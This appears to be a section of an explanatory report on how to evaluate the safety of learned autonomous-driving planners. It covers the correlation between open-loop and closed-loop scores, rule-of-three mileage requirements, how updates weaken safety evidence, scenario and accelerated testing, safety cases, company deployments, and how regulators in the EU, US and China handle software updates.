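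Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, did calculate one, using published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The NAVSIM score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC measures the avoidance of at-fault collisions, DAC staying on the road, TTC time to collision, C comfort and EP progress. Its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Simple distance from the human path, which older benchmarks use, showed no significant correlation in a separate comparison of seven planners.

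The high correlation of 0.90 helps in choosing between designs, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The best single predictor was progress, with a correlation of 0.83, while collision avoidance reached only 0.45. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score on NAVSIM, came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. All eight planners also had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate. With only eight planners, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5 for the 0.90 estimate and close to zero for the 0.45 estimate.

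The length of the test matters as well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, took planners trained on NAVSIM and let them drive in closed loop for 4 to 16 seconds. The correlation between their open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once a drive lasted longer than the path they had planned. The researchers separate two causes:

- **Different images.** Adapting the planner's visual features to the new images recovered much of the lost performance.
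- **A different objective.** Training had judged each plan as if the car would follow it to the end. In closed loop, the car follows only the beginning and then plans again, while other road users react and errors build up.

The researchers consider the second cause more important, and they tested a remedy that needs no retraining. It scores candidate plans only over the few seconds the planner can predict, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. When the surrounding vehicles reacted to the car, this raised the best planner's driving score from 60 to 79 out of 100.

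RL does not automatically avoid this problem. DiffusionDriveV2, which adds RL to an earlier planner, scored 32 in the same traffic, compared with 45 for the original. *BridgeSim* does not isolate the reason. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, which seems right, particularly for safety claims. Closed-loop scores are better evidence, but they still come from a simulator.

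### How many miles a safety claim needs

The most direct evidence comes from driving on real roads and counting failures. Suppose a policy fails r times per mile on average, and failures are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then about e^(−rn). If this chance is below 5%, a failure-free drive would be surprising, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate follows from

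e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r = 3.0 / n

Even after a policy drives 1,000 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 miles, according to the *rule of three*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied this to road deaths. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was no worse. At the 2024 rate, which the US road safety agency NHTSA estimated at about 1.2, the distance falls to 250 million miles, because a higher human death rate is easier to match.

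The next table applies the rule to this death rate and to the two human crash rates used earlier. The last column assumes 100 cars that drive day and night at 20 km/h.

| Event | Human rate | Distance needed without one | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, US average | one per 134 million km | 400 million km | 23 years |
| Police-reported crash, US average | one per 800,000 km | 2.4 million km | 50 days |
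| Crash in San Francisco | one per 24,800 km | 74,000 km | 1.5 days |

A fleet can therefore collect evidence about ordinary crashes fairly quickly, but not about deaths. Fewer crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but the link is uncertain for a new kind of driver. For example, a policy that never scrapes a parked car might still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

These are also minimum distances. If one death occurs during the test, the upper limit rises to 4.7/n, and the fleet must drive about 395 million miles to support the same claim. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires observing roughly 100 deaths, which would take more than 8 billion miles.

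Small trials can support only modest claims about safety. According to The Korea Times' *Kakao Mobility honing self-driving tech to bring robotaxi to everyday use*, the South Korean company's cars drove more than 13,000 km in Seoul's Gangnam district in 2026, and the only accident was a minor one in which another vehicle rear-ended a Kakao car. Excluding that accident, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is one per 4,300 km. That is nearly six times the San Francisco rate, so the trial could not have shown that the cars were as safe as human drivers, even with no crashes.

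The calculation also assumes that test driving resembles later use. Kakao's cars operated from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which exposed them to drunk pedestrians but not to school traffic. A company that tests mainly on easy roads can collect miles quickly but learn little about how its cars handle difficult roads.

### Every update weakens the evidence

A mileage record is evidence only about the policy that drove the miles. If the developers retrain the network, the new version may behave differently in situations where a mistake could kill someone. Average performance can also improve while an important skill gets worse, as happened with CLEAR and traffic signs.

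To collect 250 million miles between monthly updates, a company would need about 30,000 cars driving day and night at 20 km/h. A policy that kept learning on the road would be even harder to test, because it might change every few minutes, before any one version had driven enough miles for a meaningful record.

The earlier record still applies wherever an update leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, so developers need new evidence only for the changed part. Suppose an update changes the car's behaviour in 0.1% of its miles. If developers want deaths in those miles to add no more than a tenth of the human death rate to the total, the rate there has to stay below 1.2 deaths per million miles. The rule of three then requires 2.5 million miles in the changed situations. Collecting them through ordinary driving would take 2.5 billion miles, ten times the original test, so developers have to seek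 out those situations.

This depends on finding every situation in which the two versions differ. Developers can run both on the same recordings and compare their plans, but that is an open-loop test, so the plans do not affect what happens next in the recording. On the road, a small difference in speed may bring the new version to a junction at a different moment, in a situation the old version never met.

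Fixing failures also distorts the mileage count. If a company corrects its policy after each crash and counts only the miles driven since the last correction, the current version always has a crash-free record, even if each correction introduces a new weakness.

### What can replace mileage

#### Scenario tests

A scenario test stages one situation many times, such as a child stepping out from behind a van at different distances. The overall failure rate comes from multiplying how often each scenario occurs by how often the policy fails in it, then adding the results. Suppose a scenario occurs once every 100,000 km and the car passes 300 varied tests of it without a failure. By the rule of three, the policy fails in at most 1% of cases, or once per 10 million km. Supporting the same claim through ordinary driving would take 30 million km without such a failure.

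Scenario testing loses its advantage when there are many scenarios. If a thousand scenarios each have an upper limit of one failure per 10 million km, the limits add up to one failure per 10,000 km. That total also leaves out situations nobody thought of. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) find that neither scenario testing nor mileage testing is always better. They add that the field lacks sound rules for when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk.

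#### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more frequent in simulation and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of a traffic situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate after n drives is

(1/n) Σ crashᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where crashᵢ is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one drive in a million, and the policy crashes in 1% of such cases. Observing 100 of these crashes would take 10 billion ordinary drives. If the simulator produces the cut-in in every tenth drive, 100,000 drives are enough, and each crash counts as only 0.00001 of one.

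In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used RL to train the vehicles around the one being tested to create dangerous situations at the right moments. They removed uneventful steps from the training data, leaving the few informative ones. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real vehicle on a track with virtual traffic around it.

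The correction needs an accurate value for p(x). If cut-ins are really ten times as common as in the traffic data, the car will crash in them ten times as often as estimated. Acceleration also cannot correct errors in the simulator's images or vehicle dynamics, so the estimated crash rate can be very precise and still be wrong for real roads.

#### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. One claim in a robotaxi's safety case might be that the car will stop for pedestrians at crossings. The developers would support it with separate evidence on detection in rain, braking distances, how well simulated crossings match track tests, and what happens if the main computer fails.

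This structure helps with updates because it shows which evidence a change affects. New network weights do not alter the brakes, for example. But in an end-to-end system, one set of weights handles most of perception and planning, so retraining affects nearly every claim about both. A separate safety filter makes the safety argument easier because its rules can stay the same while the policy changes. The developers still have to check whether the new policy brings the car into situations that the filter cannot handle.

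A safety case does not create new evidence. Many of its claims can depend on the same false assumption about the simulator, and developers have an interest in finding the argument convincing. Independent review therefore matters more for a safety case than for a simple count of miles.

### What companies put on the road

Xiaomi's developers have tested DriveRL in real traffic on a small fleet of cars. They trained this version by self-play in scenes from the company's own recordings. To prepare it for imperfect perception, they mixed recorded outputs from the cars' perception systems with the exact positions and varied the simulation extensively. In the car, separate modules detect objects, build the local map and supply the route. *DriveZero*'s camera-only planner was not part of this trial.

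The developers' demonstration on a crowded urban road shows that a policy trained by RL from random weights can control a real car in dense traffic. They give no mileage, takeover or collision figures, so the demonstration doesn't measure how safely the policy drives.

Kakao currently combines a rule-based planner with a learned one. It plans to use a single end-to-end model for perception and decisions by the end of 2026, while keeping rule-based checks on those decisions. The Korea Times compares the end-to-end approach to learning by watching millions of hours of driving, which suggests imitation learning more than reinforcement learning.

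Waymo described a similar separation in its 2025 article *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. It trains its policy with RL in simulation, while a separate layer in the car checks the paths the policy generates. The company tests improved versions before releasing them to the fleet. This keeps exploration off the street and each released version fixed, as both statistical evaluation and regulatory review require.

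### How regulators treat testing and updates

Vehicle approval systems are generally designed for software that changes only when the manufacturer releases a new version. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021 and applied by the European Union, requires manufacturers to run an audited system for managing updates. Before each release, they must assess whether it affects any function that an authority has approved. If it does, they must return to the authority, which can extend the approval or require new tests. A network that changed its own weights while driving would fit poorly into this procedure because there would be no fixed version to assess.

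The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, combine scenario tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting after the vehicles enter service. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible, partly by comparing it with physical tests. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative safety target. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million km at 20 km/h.

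The United States has relied more on acting after vehicles are released. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls, which may involve only a software update. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. States control access to their roads. California, for instance, issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment.

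China's 2021 national rules for road tests require companies to test on closed tracks first and to have someone ready to take over. Since 2022 manufacturers have had to register over-the-air updates with the industry ministry, and they need its approval for updates that change automated driving at level 3 or above, where the system drives and the person need not watch the road constantly. A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.
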